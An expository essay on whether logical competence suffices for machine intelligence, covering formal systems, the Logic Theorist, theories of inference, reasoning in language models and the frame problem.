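# Whether logical competence is sufficient for intelligence: reasoning without understanding in artificial systems

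## Formal derivation and the claim that it is enough

Logical competence is the ability to reliably derive what follows from given premises, whatever they are about. Computers have had some of it since the 1950s. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about the sufficiency claim, which holds that logical competence is enough to make a machine intelligent. Critics object that a machine could derive correct conclusions without understanding what any of them are about, and they doubt that such a machine would be intelligent. Defenders reply that this understanding either consists of the right kind of symbol processing or isn't needed for intelligence.

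Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that reasoning "is but reckoning", which Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, counted as the earliest expression of the computational view of thought. Hobbes had no exact account of how one reckons with thoughts rather than numbers. Logicians worked one out between 1879, when Gottlob Frege published the first modern formal logic, and 1936, when Alan Turing described a general computing machine. Their account centres on the formal system.

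### A derivation with meaningless symbols

A formal system consists of an alphabet of symbols, strings of those symbols that serve as axioms, and rules for producing new strings from old ones. The Oxford mathematics notes *Formal systems* define a derivation as a finite sequence of strings, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier strings by one of the rules. The last string is a theorem. To show what follows from particular premises, a derivation can start from those premises as well as the axioms.

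Douglas Hofstadter devised a very small example for his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and the MIT course notes *Meaning and Form in Mathematics* set it out. The alphabet has three symbols: `p`, `q` and the hyphen. Let x, y and z stand for any rows of hyphens. Then:

- every string of the form `xp-qx-` is an axiom;
- from a string of the form `xpyqz`, one may produce `xpy-qz-`.

Here is a derivation of three lines.

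```
1.  --p-q---        axiom, with two hyphens for x
2.  --p--q----      from line 1 by the rule
3.  --p---q-----    from line 2 by the rule
```

Line 1 is the axiom pattern with each x replaced by two hyphens. Line 2 is line 1 with one hyphen added just before the `q` and one at the end, which is the only change the rule permits. Line 3 makes the same change to line 2. A person can check all three lines without knowing what `p` and `q` stand for, and a machine can do it just as well.

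Most readers will have noticed that `p` can mean "plus" and `q` "equals", so that line 3 reads "2 plus 3 equals 5", but the derivation did not use these meanings. The rules fit another reading equally well, in which `p` means "equals", `q` means "taken from", and line 3 reads "2 equals 3 taken from 5".

Haugeland compared formal systems to games. In chess or in logic, only the tokens, the positions and the permitted moves matter. There are no borderline cases, and a player can determine whether a move is legal with a finite number of checks. Whatever the tokens may mean concerns the outside world and is not part of the game. He defined a computer as an automatic formal system, a physical device that makes the moves by itself.

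### Where meaning comes in

A system's syntax is its rules for forming and transforming strings. Its semantics gives the strings their meanings and so determines whether they are true. Validity is a semantic property. An argument is valid when its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are all true. "All whales are fish, all fish have gills, so all whales have gills" is valid, although its first premise and its conclusion are false. An argument is sound when it is valid and its premises are also true, so the whale argument is not sound.

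Logicians also call a whole system "sound" when its rules never lead from truth to falsehood. A system can be unsound even when its derivations show no fault. Suppose someone adds the axiom pattern `xp-qx` to Hofstadter's system. Then `--p-q--` is an axiom, and the old rule turns it into `--p--q---`, which means "2 plus 2 equals 3" on the "plus" reading. Every step passes the check by shape, but the check shows only that somebody followed the rules. Confidence in the result requires a separate argument that the rules fit the intended meaning.

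First-order logic, the large part of logic that deals with "and", "not", "all" and "some", can be carried out by rules that depend only on the shapes of symbols. The usual rules are sound, meaning that they never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that they are also complete, meaning that every valid first-order argument has a derivation. A machine with no access to meaning can therefore, given enough time, reach any conclusion that follows from first-order premises. This is probably the best reason to take the sufficiency claim seriously. In his 1934 Princeton lectures, quoted in Kennedy (2021), Gödel described a formal system as consisting only of symbols and mechanical rules, but added that people use the symbols' intended meaning as a guide when they set the system up.

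The bare hyphens lack what philosophers call intentionality, the property of being about something, as a belief about Paris is about Paris. The term has no special connection with intending to do things. A road sign can also be about Paris, but only because people use it that way. Much of the dispute over thinking machines concerns whether a machine's symbols could ever be about anything without depending, as the sign does, on people to interpret them.

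### The Logic Theorist

The first serious attempt to produce intelligence through formal derivation dates from 1956. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw designed the Logic Theorist, a program to find proofs in elementary logic. Newell and Simon (1956) described it in *The Logic Theory Machine*, a report for the RAND Corporation. History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* quotes Simon's recollection of simulating the program with people in January 1956, before it ran on a computer. He gave cards with parts of the program to his wife, his three children and some graduate students, and each of them acted as one component.

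In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) reported a test of the computer version. They stored in its memory the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic, and then gave it the first 52 theorems of chapter 2 in order. After proving a theorem, the program could use it in later proofs. It proved 38 of the 52, about half of them in under a minute each. For theorem 2.85 it found a better proof than the book's.

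The experimenters then erased the proved theorems and asked the program to prove theorem 2.12 again. It had taken about ten seconds the first time, but now it failed. When they put back one earlier theorem, 2.03, as a hint, it succeeded in fifteen minutes.

Newell and colleagues thought the Logic Theorist helped explain intelligence, mainly because it showed how a sequence of simple mechanical steps could solve a difficult problem. People had found this hard to see, and the program was a complete list of steps that did it. Newell and colleagues concluded that "nothing more need be added to the constitution of a successful problem solver". They also stressed that speed did not explain the program's success. The rules of logic determine which steps are legal but not which are worth taking, so a program that tries everything soon has too many possibilities to check. They estimated that the main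 exhaustive method they had devised would have needed hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. The Logic Theorist searched selectively, using rules of thumb (heuristics) like those people use, and like people it did better with hints and with problems in a helpful order.

They knew the standard objection, that two things can do the same job by different processes. They answered that no other theory of problem solving had been worked out in enough detail to show that it could do the job at all. That answer held for only a few years, until another program, on an IBM 704 computer, proved all of the more than 200 theorems in the first five chapters of *Principia* in about 37 minutes, most of it spent on input and output. The program used a decision procedure, which determines mechanically whether a formula is a theorem. Nobody now disputes that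 a machine can find proofs by purely formal means, but its success is weak evidence that people find them in the same way.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Twenty years after the Logic Theorist, its makers Newell and Simon made a more general claim about intelligence in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that contains structures built out of symbols and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. They hypothesized that such a machine has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

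Newell and Simon used "necessary" to mean that any system with general intelligence, including a human being, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. They used "sufficient" to mean that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. Psychologists test the necessity claim by trying to model human thought as symbol processing, and AI researchers test the sufficiency claim by building programs for tasks that seem to demand intelligence. Newell and Simon said they had no proof. They called the hypothesis an empirical generalisation, comparable to the germ theory of disease, and allowed that it could be false.

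The claim that formal derivation is enough for intelligence descends from the sufficiency half of Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis, but goes further. Newell and Simon did not think that every symbol system is intelligent, or that correct derivation makes it so. They thought intelligence also depended heavily on how the system was organised, especially how it organised its search. They also built a link to the world into their definition. An expression designates an object, they wrote, if the expression enables the system to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. They described formal logic, by contrast, as a game with meaningless tokens. They considered it a necessary early stage that had made progress by setting meaning aside, and wrote that symbols that designate arrived with the programming techniques of 1956.

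Designation in their sense may not amount to intentionality. Their model case was an address in computer memory that gives access to another list of symbols, which seems very different from a belief about Paris. Still, an argument that derivation alone is not enough does not refute their hypothesis unless it also shows that designation and organisation cannot supply what is missing.

### Behaviour, intelligence and understanding

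Newell and Simon wrote about intelligent *action*, meaning behaviour that suits a system's ends and adapts to its surroundings. They said that people can recognise it by its effects. Other writers have moved freely from intelligent action to intelligence, and then to understanding. Whether formal derivation is enough is a separate question for each of the three, and a person can consistently answer yes for one and no for another.

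Whether logical competence is enough for intelligent behaviour is mostly a question for engineers, who can build a machine that is good at formal derivation and see whether it behaves intelligently. One reason for pessimism is the frame problem, the difficulty of working out efficiently what an action leaves unchanged.

Even a machine that performs very well may not be intelligent, because how it produces its behaviour may matter as well as the behaviour itself. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up a stored reply to every possible conversation. Its replies would be sensible, but it would not work anything out. A machine that derives its conclusions has a stronger claim to intelligence because it does work something out, but it remains to be argued whether it works out enough, and in the right way.

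Simon's children could hold their cards and carry out their instructions without knowing any logic. John Searle's Chinese room argument of 1980 similarly imagines a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he cannot read. If Searle is right, following formal rules is not enough for understanding. To conclude that it is not enough for intelligence either, one must also assume that intelligence requires understanding, which a defender of the sufficiency claim can deny. The argument's success also depends on whether understanding is an internal model of the subject, an ability, the right causal history, or a kind of conscious experience.

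### Language models and proof assistants

The present debate centres on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on a great many adjustable numbers called weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the network receives enormous quantities of text and computes, at each point, a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The pretrained network can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Posttraining adjusts the weights further, using example conversations and answers that people have ranked. At this stage the most advanced models also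 learn to write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text before the final answer. Because the model uses what it has already written to produce each new token, the trace can work like scratch paper, and it allows models to solve problems with many steps that they cannot solve in one pass. The trace is not a transcript of a derivation, though, and Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which its logical validity had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was right.

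The Logic Theorist's programmers wrote its rules of inference into it. A language model's handling of "if" comes from training, and no line in its weights states the rule that "if A then B" and "A" together yield "B". The model is still a formal system in one sense, since the computer that runs it does arithmetic on the weights by exact rules. But Haugeland pointed out that one object can be several different machines at different levels of description, and that a machine can infallibly follow quite fallible rules. A computer can get every multiplication right and still print an invalid argument, so exact arithmetic does not settle whether a model is logically competent at the level of sentences. Millière and Buckner warn against a shortcut in the other direction, inferring that a model cannot reason because pretraining rewarded it only for predicting tokens. They call this inference the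 redescription fallacy.

Only study of the trained model can settle the matter, and that study should distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, which is what a system does on a particular occasion or test. A system can perform well without competence, for instance when the test questions were in its training text. Poor performance isn't proof of incompetence either. Most of the Logic Theorist's 14 failures came when it ran out of time or memory, so we can learn little from them about what its methods could have proved on a bigger machine.

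Proof assistants have none of this obscurity, because they do what the check of Hofstadter's hyphens did, on a far larger scale. A proof assistant such as Lean takes a theorem and a proof, both in a formal language, checks every step mechanically against the rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. Mathematicians seldom write in enough detail for this. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) reports knowing of nobody who has submitted an article whose proofs strictly follow David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements. Someone must first translate the ordinary proof into the formal language, and AI systems now do some of that work, including for proofs that they themselves produced in 2026. If the translated statement differs from the theorem the mathematician had in mind, Lean will not detect the mistake and will accept any valid proof of that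 statement.

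## What makes a step an inference

The proof assistant Lean can confirm that each line of a proof follows from earlier lines. But "follows from" is a relation that holds between statements whether or not anyone thinks of them, while inference is the act of drawing a conclusion. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), the philosopher Paul Boghossian describes an argument as a set of propositions and an inference as a movement of thought, a distinction he credits to Gilbert Harman. A person can read a whole argument aloud without inferring anything, and perhaps a machine can too.

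Boghossian's usual example comes from *What is inference?* (2012). Someone wakes up and recalls that it rained last night. She knows that if it rained last night, the streets are wet, so she concludes that they are wet and chooses her shoes accordingly. Logicians call this pattern modus ponens, which derives "B" from "if A then B" and "A". A theorem prover (a program that searches for derivations, such as the Logic Theorist) can take the same step with formulas, and a language model can complete it in English.

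Some sequences of thoughts are clearly not inferences. Boghossian imagines a gloomy man who thinks about the suffering in the world whenever he notices he is having fun. The content of the first thought prompts the second, but he does not conclude the second from the first. An account of inference should explain what the woman choosing her shoes has that he lacks.

### Carroll's regress

Perhaps she also accepts that her conclusion follows from her premises. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), showed that this cannot be the whole answer. In his dialogue, Achilles writes down two premises and a conclusion adapted from Euclid:

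- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him by logic to accept it. Achilles asks him to grant a further statement:

- C: If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise grants C, and Achilles adds it to the list. There are now three premises, and the Tortoise still has not accepted Z. He points out that someone could accept A, B and C without seeing that Z follows from them, so Achilles needs another statement:

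- D: If A, B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise also grants D, then requires E, the same claim about A, B, C and D. When the narrator returns, they have written down about a thousand steps, with several million to come.

Everything the Tortoise grants is true, and Z follows from A and B alone. Achilles goes wrong by treating the rule as one more premise. However many premises he adds, someone still has to move from them to the conclusion. Hofstadter's hyphen system avoids the problem because its rule is not one of its strings, and a person with only the axioms could never write line 2.

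Machines avoid Carroll's regress. When a theorem prover's memory contains "A" and "if A then B", its program writes "B" without looking up a formula that permits the step. But the gloomy man also moves from one thought to the next without consulting a further premise. The regress shows that some steps must happen this way, but not which of them are inferences.

### The Taking Condition

*Against the Taking Condition* (McHugh and Way, 2016) quotes Boghossian's answer, the Taking Condition: "Inferring necessarily involves the thinker taking his premises to support his ...". The thinker must also draw the conclusion because he takes the premises to support it. The gloomy man fails the condition, since he doesn't regard his own fun as evidence of suffering elsewhere.

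Boghossian is interested in inference because of its role in the theory of knowledge. When people infer, they make the premises their reason for believing the conclusion. That reason can be good or bad, and they are responsible for having reasoned well or badly. Digestion can also go well or badly, but nobody is responsible for it in this way because nobody controls it directly. Boghossian excludes machines on the same ground, since we blame a program's designers, builders or users when it reasons badly.

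This argument rules out machines quickly, but it proves less than it may seem to. Boghossian acknowledges that he is stipulating which notion of inference he means, and he allows that a less demanding notion may fit what machines do. A defender of the sufficiency claim can agree that a theorem prover deserves no blame and ask why it would have to deserve blame to be intelligent.

The Taking Condition could also bring back Carroll's regress. If taking is a belief that the premises support the conclusion, and this belief works as an extra premise, the thinker is in the same position as Achilles. Boghossian sees two places where a regress could start, since the thinker might need one inference to arrive at the taking state and another to get from that state to the conclusion. He answers that people arrive at the taking state by intuition, a vivid impression that whenever premises like these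 are true, the conclusion must be true too. To explain how the state then leads to the conclusion, he describes a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left. The intention controls the stroke without any inference.

Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, doubts that calling the state an intuition helps. The state still involves accepting that the premises support the conclusion, and if an inference needs justification, so does that acceptance. The tennis player also resembles a machine fairly closely. If a conditional intention can guide a stroke without inference, Boghossian needs a further reason to deny that a conditional rule can guide a program in the same way, and the only one he offers is responsibility.

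Other critics object that the condition demands too much reflection, because believing that premises support a conclusion requires some concept of support, which young children and animals may not have. The piping plover, a small shorebird, pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, but stops doing this for a particular animal if it learns that the animal is harmless. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith counts this as reasoning. Melis describes a more striking case, an experiment that Josep Call ran with great apes. The experimenter showed an ape two empty cups, hid them behind a screen while putting food in one, then removed the screen and showed the ape that one cup was empty. Many apes immediately chose the other cup without checking it, as if they had reasoned "this one or that one; not this one; so that one". They may have done this by updating a mental picture,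 without anything like the words "or" and "not".

Boghossian replies that taking can be tacit. People who have learned to use a phone follow the rules for using it without thinking about them, and can recall the rules if something goes wrong. He conjectures that children grasp what "follows from" means at about three or four. With tacit taking, his account covers quick, effortless human inferences, but it still excludes animals, because he doubts that they could have done otherwise.

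Supporters of the condition also point out that it would be odd to say "it rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain doesn't support that". McHugh and Way reply that it is just as odd to believe something while believing that there is no reason to believe it. Yet a belief cannot always require a second belief that there is a reason for it, since the second would require a third, and so on. Such statements are odd because the speaker is being irrational, and that explanation works whether or not taking is part of inference. Wright (2012) would drop the condition, as would Smithies in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*. Melis wants to save a weaker version, in which the reasoner merely has a feeling that the step is right. An ape could have such a feeling, and it does not start the regress because it is not the acceptance of a statement.

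### Inference without taking

Nicholas Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, distinguishes steps by how a system computes them. He calls a step content-specific if it leads reliably to the truth only because of the particular things it is about. For example, a person may go straight from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks". That usually works, but it doesn't help the person work out whether parrots fly. In contrast, a thinker who reasons "All sparrows fly, Abe is a sparrow, so Abe flies" can reason about robins or meerkats in exactly the same way. Shea calls this non-content-specific computation, and suggests that it is what people have in mind when they contrast following a rule with associating one thing with another.

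The woman with the shoes could have done either. If long experience has linked rain with wet streets in her mind, she might go directly from one thought to the other without using the conditional. She would still form the same belief and choose the same shoes.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, add further requirements. They define a bare inferential transition as a step from one mental state to another that meets three conditions:

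- Both states have parts arranged as in a sentence. "Bananas are often yellow" divides correctly into words, whereas one can cut up a picture of a banana anywhere.
- The system has a built-in rule that applies to the states because of this structure. The rule must be a logical one, so a built-in step from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" doesn't count.
- Nothing else is responsible for the step.

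Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count a rule as built into a system if the system produces what the rule specifies whenever the rule applies, barring interference. The system needn't represent the rule anywhere, so Carroll's regress doesn't arise. The thinker doesn't have to approve of the step either. A logician who rejects modus ponens on theoretical grounds may still make it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reserve "rich inferential transition" for steps that the thinker is disposed to endorse by thinking "A, therefore B".

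Their best evidence comes from experiments on people. In one from 2012, Reverberi and colleagues displayed a sentence of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds. They then flashed "p" for 50 milliseconds, between masking images so that people didn't consciously see it. This made "q" easier to process. When they flashed "q" instead, "p" did not become easier to process, although the first sentence had mentioned it too. This result fits modus ponens, which goes only from "p" to "q", better than a mere association, which should have worked in both directions.

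In another experiment, published by Handley and colleagues in 2011, people read modus ponens arguments and judged either whether the conclusion followed or whether it was believable. They judged logic faster and more accurately than believability. A conflict between the two, as in a valid argument that a feather is heavy, impaired judgments of believability but hardly affected judgments of logic. People seem to carry out simple modus ponens automatically, which is hard to reconcile with the view that inference has to be deliberate. Boghossian could still say that the taking was tacit, but then it is hard to see what experiment could count against his view.

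In 2019, Cameron Buckner set a lower bound for inference meant to include animals. As Millière and Buckner summarise it, the states involved need not resemble sentences and the rules need not be rules of logic. An animal can infer by comparing its situation with rich internal maps or models, using rules of thumb that work in its environment. The Brains Blog's *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) replaces the sharp line with a continuum from merely causal transitions to conscious inference in language.

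### One step in three reasoners

The accounts give different verdicts on modus ponens in a person, a theorem prover and a language model.

| Account | Person | Theorem prover | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking Condition | Inference, with tacit taking if the step is quick | Not inference | Not inference, at least on Boghossian's view of machines |
| Non-content-specific computation | Yes, if the person uses the conditional and not just a habit | Yes | Yes, if it handles every A and B in the same way |
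| Bare inferential transition | Yes, if thoughts have sentence-like structure | The rule fits, but the formulas may not mean anything to the machine | Unsettled |
| Lower bound | Yes | Presumably, since it relaxes the other requirements | Yes, if general procedures guide the step and not memorised answers |

The theorem prover's formulas have the structure that the third account requires, and its rule is purely logical. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also assume that the states in an inference are mental representations with meanings. If a prover's formulas are about nothing, like Hofstadter's hyphens, then its steps have the form of an inference but don't connect any thoughts. This is the strongest challenge to the claim that logical competence is sufficient for intelligence, and a better theory of rules will not answer it.

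Whether the language model makes an inference depends on how it works, and the rain example is a poor test of that. So much text connects rain with wet streets that a model could write "wet" without using the conditional. A more informative test would be to tell the model that if it rained last night, the streets are purple, and that it did rain. A system that applies modus ponens whatever the premises are about should answer "purple" just as reliably as "wet".

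### Content effects

Psychologists have long used mismatches between an argument's validity and the truth of its conclusion to study how people reason. For example, the syllogism "all dogs are animals, some animals are brown, so some dogs are brown" is invalid, since the brown animals might all have been horses, but many people accept such arguments because the conclusion is true. A content effect is a change in logical accuracy caused by an argument's subject matter.

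In the Wason selection task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people get it wrong, but they do better when a task of the same form concerns something familiar, such as checking whether anyone in a bar is drinking under age.

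In a study published in 2024, Lampinen and colleagues gave language models both kinds of problem, along with a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Millière and Buckner report that the models, like people, were more accurate when believability agreed with logic. When the two conflicted, the models' errors tended to be in the same direction as people's. The models were also less confident on the problems that people took longer to answer.

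A theorem prover has no content effects, so these models were not simply applying formal rules, and they fell short of logical competence. People fall short too, though perhaps not on simple modus ponens, where the experiment with the heavy feather found little effect. The study covers models from 2024 and earlier, and models have since improved so much at logical problems that its results are a poor guide to the size of the effect today. The more lasting lesson is that a system can make such errors either because it has no general rule or because something interferes with the rule it has.

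### Looking for the rule

Researchers can't distinguish between these possibilities from answers alone, so they have looked for the rule inside the network. Millière and Buckner describe two results from 2025. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network that language models use, to find the values of variables in short symbolic programs. For instance, if a program sets `a` to 5, `b` to `a` and `c` to `b`, the network has to follow the chain back from `c` to 5. They then altered the network's internal states to see which of them its answers depended on. They found that the network had learned to use its internal states as a kind of memory with addresses. Specialised components passed information from one position in the program to another in the same way, whichever variables and values were involved.

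Early in training, the network relied on shallow shortcuts tied to particular content, and the general mechanism replaced them later. This is good evidence that non-content-specific computation can arise from statistical learning without a programmer putting it there. It's less clear that the mechanism performs bare inferential transitions, because nobody has shown that its states have sentence-like structure. The network also learned only from symbolic programs, where a general method is the best way to succeed. With ordinary text, it also helps to know facts about particular things, such as that dogs bark.

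In the language models they studied, Kim and colleagues found a circuit, a small part of the network that does a particular job, that handled syllogisms the same way whatever they were about. But knowledge about the world, stored in other parts of the model, could override the circuit, especially when the logical answer conflicted with what is true.

One might say that such a model has logical competence but sometimes fails in performance. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat a mistake as a performance error if another system interrupts the one that has the rule. But they also say that a belief or desire cannot block a rule that is truly built in. Only something at a lower level can, such as a memory limit or a blow to the head. Whether the circuit's rule is built in therefore depends on whether the model's stored knowledge amounts to belief. If it does, the circuit contains a rule that the model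 merely tends to follow.

### Do reasoning traces carry the reasoning?

The most advanced models write out their reasoning. When a person works through a proof on paper, each line is an input to the next, and a mistake in line 2 will usually spoil line 3. If a model's written reasoning works the same way, we can read its steps there and may not need to search for circuits.

In 2025, Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues trained models on traces that were invalid as procedures for solving the problem, or even nonsensical. Millière and Buckner report that these models could still answer correctly, and in some cases did better than models trained on valid traces. So a trace can help a model reach the right answer without being an argument for it.

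The result shows that a trace needn't be valid to be useful, at least for models trained in this way. It does not show that the content of valid traces makes no difference to a model trained on them, or that no inference takes place inside the network while the model writes. It does mean that a well-argued trace is not proof that the model reached its answer by that argument.

### Whether "reasoning" is the wrong word

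The computer scientist Bertram Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, thinks that researchers should stop using the word for language models. Most definitions of reasoning mention thinking logically and systematically, and he argues that nothing in a model's design or training enforces logic. He describes a model as a Markov kernel, a function κ that takes the text so far, up to some maximum length, and gives a probability to each possible continuation. Following a logical rule would then mean that

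κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

whenever y follows from x by the rule. Here x might be the two premises about rain and y the conclusion that the streets are wet. The smaller δ is, the more faithfully the model follows the rule. Højer adds a second measure, of how much the probabilities change when someone rewords x without affecting its logic. Training optimises neither quantity directly. When a model gets the logic right, he concludes, it is reproducing regularities in its data. He would prefer the term "inference" in the statistician's sense, which is close to "prediction" and requires much less than any of the philosophers' accounts.

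The formula needs some repair because the same rule often yields several conclusions from the same premises. "It is cold and wet" yields both "it is cold" and "it is wet", and a model can't give both a probability near 1 as the next sentence. More seriously, the kernel description fits too many things. A theorem prover with limited memory also takes the text so far and produces a continuation with probability 1. The description specifies which outputs follow which inputs, but not how the system gets from one to the other, and Shea, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think the how is what matters. Concluding from this description that a model cannot reason would commit the redescription fallacy.

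Højer is more convincing when he says that models come with no guarantee of consistency, since they can change their answer when only irrelevant details change. The usual reply is that people have no such guarantee either. They accept invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions and fail Wason's selection task, and nobody infers that they can't reason. This is a good reply to an argument from mistakes alone, but similar mistakes can have different causes. We have separate evidence that people use a rule, such as the one-way effect of the 50-millisecond flash. The syllogism circuit is the same general kind of evidence for language models, though a model's other knowledge can override it.

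## What intelligence requires beyond valid steps and correct answers

Even if nothing could override a machine's rule for modus ponens, the machine would still have to choose which premises to use and which conclusions are worth drawing, and modus ponens doesn't determine either choice. So valid steps may not be enough for intelligent behaviour. Correct answers may not be enough for intelligence either, because a machine could produce them without thinking.

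### Logic and belief

In *Logic and Reasoning*, Harman (1984) used "reasoning" to mean a procedure for changing one's beliefs, which removes beliefs as well as adding them. He argued that it is a mistake to treat reasoning as a kind of proof, as people often do. Modus ponens only concerns what follows from what, so it doesn't imply that anyone who believes "A" and "if A then B" should come to believe "B".

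Suppose a woman believes that it rained last night and that if it rained, the streets are wet. If she looks outside and the streets are dry, she should give up one of these beliefs. Logic shows that they can't both be true, but not which one to drop.

A true conclusion may not be worth drawing. Someone who knows that it rained last night could validly derive "it rained last night or the moon is cheese", and could keep adding alternatives without end. A machine could derive a million such conclusions an hour without reaching a useful one, such as which shoes to wear. Harman called this clutter, and thought it would be irrational for a finite mind to fill itself with as many consequences of its beliefs as possible. People do believe, in a sense, that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, but such beliefs are only implicit in others and don't have to be stored separately.

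Valid steps can also lead from reasonable beliefs to an unreasonable one. Harman pointed out that what follows from two premises together is often less probable than either of them. Suppose someone is 90% sure of each of ten unrelated claims. Together the claims entail that all ten are true, but the probability of that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Contradictions cause worse trouble, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. If a machine's memory contains both "the shop is open" and "the shop is not open", it can derive "the shop is open or the moon is cheese" from the first, then "the moon is cheese" from that and the second. Birnbaum (1991), in *Rigor mortis*, raised this problem against AI researchers who modelled thought on deduction. Beliefs come from perception and learning, which are fallible, so any real system will probably have some beliefs that conflict. People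 cope with this fairly well. Harman even thought a rational person ought to believe that at least one of her beliefs is false, which guarantees that they can't all be true.

One can object that not all reasoning changes beliefs. A mathematician may work out the consequences of a hypothesis she expects to refute, and deduction is then a much larger part of her reasoning. But she still has to decide which consequences to look for. Harman himself felt, "perhaps irrationally", that logic must have some special role in reasoning, although nobody had managed to say what it was.

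In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1987) thought that logic leaves out motivation. Whether a conclusion is worth drawing depends on what the reasoner wants and expects to gain from it, which the premises don't specify. Two agents with the same beliefs might be "competent or comatose, depending on their motivations".

### Search explosion

Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that every valid first-order argument has a derivation, but a machine still has to find it. If ten steps are legal at each point, there are 100 possible derivations of two steps and 10²⁰ of twenty steps. A computer that checked a billion derivations a second would need about 3,000 years to check all those with twenty steps, and ten times as long for twenty-one. This growth is known as search explosion, and Newell and Simon regarded averting it as the task of intelligence.

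The Logic Theorist used heuristics to keep its searches short, but a machine with bad heuristics makes equally valid steps. A defender of the sufficiency claim can fairly say that search skill is part of logical competence, since a machine without it can't reliably derive much. However, the Logic Theorist's programmers gave it the theorems to prove, and skill at deriving a given statement doesn't include knowing which statements are worth deriving.

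### The frame problem

It is particularly hard to limit the number of conclusions when a machine reasons about a changing world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules:

- after someone paints an object a certain colour, it has that colour;
- after someone moves an object to a certain place, it is in that place.

Someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. Anybody would say that it is now blue and in the garden. A machine given only two rules, that painting an object gives it the new colour and that moving an object puts it in the new place, can derive that it is in the garden. It can't derive that the object is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

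The programmer can add statements, called frame axioms, that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position. Since most actions leave most properties unchanged, a system with M actions and N properties needs nearly M × N frame axioms. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is almost 100,000. The frame problem, in its original form, is how to avoid having to list them all.

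An obvious solution is a default rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic can't express such a rule, because adding premises never removes a conclusion. If the machine has concluded that the object is still blue and then learns that someone moved it into a pot of red paint, it needs to withdraw that conclusion. Researchers devised new logics that allow this, but these logics didn't always handle very simple stories correctly. In one story, someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots at Fred. The gun should stay loaded during the wait, so Fred should die. But some of the new logics also allowed the gun to become unloaded during the wait, leaving Fred alive, because each outcome departs from the default only once: either Fred dies or the gun becomes unloaded.

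Researchers have more or less solved the technical frame problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, but philosophers used the name for a wider problem about relevance, which Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considered only superficially related. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard, for example, has to update its beliefs. The cup has moved but the teapot hasn't, and if there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. A robot that knew as much as a person could hardly check all its beliefs every time it moved an arm, but if it updated only those its task directly involved, it would overlook the spoon.

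The robot could consider only what is relevant, but relevance depends on the situation. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now exposed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that rules for relevance would lead to a regress. To apply them, the robot must recognise its situation. It can only do that by picking out the relevant features, which requires a rule for some broader situation. This resembles Carroll's regress, where each rule that Achilles wrote down needed another to connect it with the conclusion. Something other than a further written rule has to end both regresses.

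A practical reply is that people overlook spoons too, so a robot may stop thinking at a rough cut-off and still do as well as people do. The philosopher Jerry Fodor answered that this leaves the original question open, because someone still has to say where the cut-off should be.

### Written logic and its critics

For a long time, the main alternative to giving a machine problems one by one was to give it common sense in the form of logic. Researchers known as logicists hoped to write down what people know about the everyday world and let machines deduce what they needed. Drew McDermott, who had been a logicist himself (Reichgelt, 1987), attacked the project in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987).

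McDermott complained that "very few interesting inferences are deductions". In one of his examples, a person who sees an empty soda cup may conclude that somebody drank the soda. That conclusion is usually right, but it doesn't follow, because somebody could have poured the soda away. Diagnosis, detective work and most of science involve inferences of this kind. Birnbaum added reasoning from examples, reasoning by analogy, and starting from a faulty guess and then correcting it.

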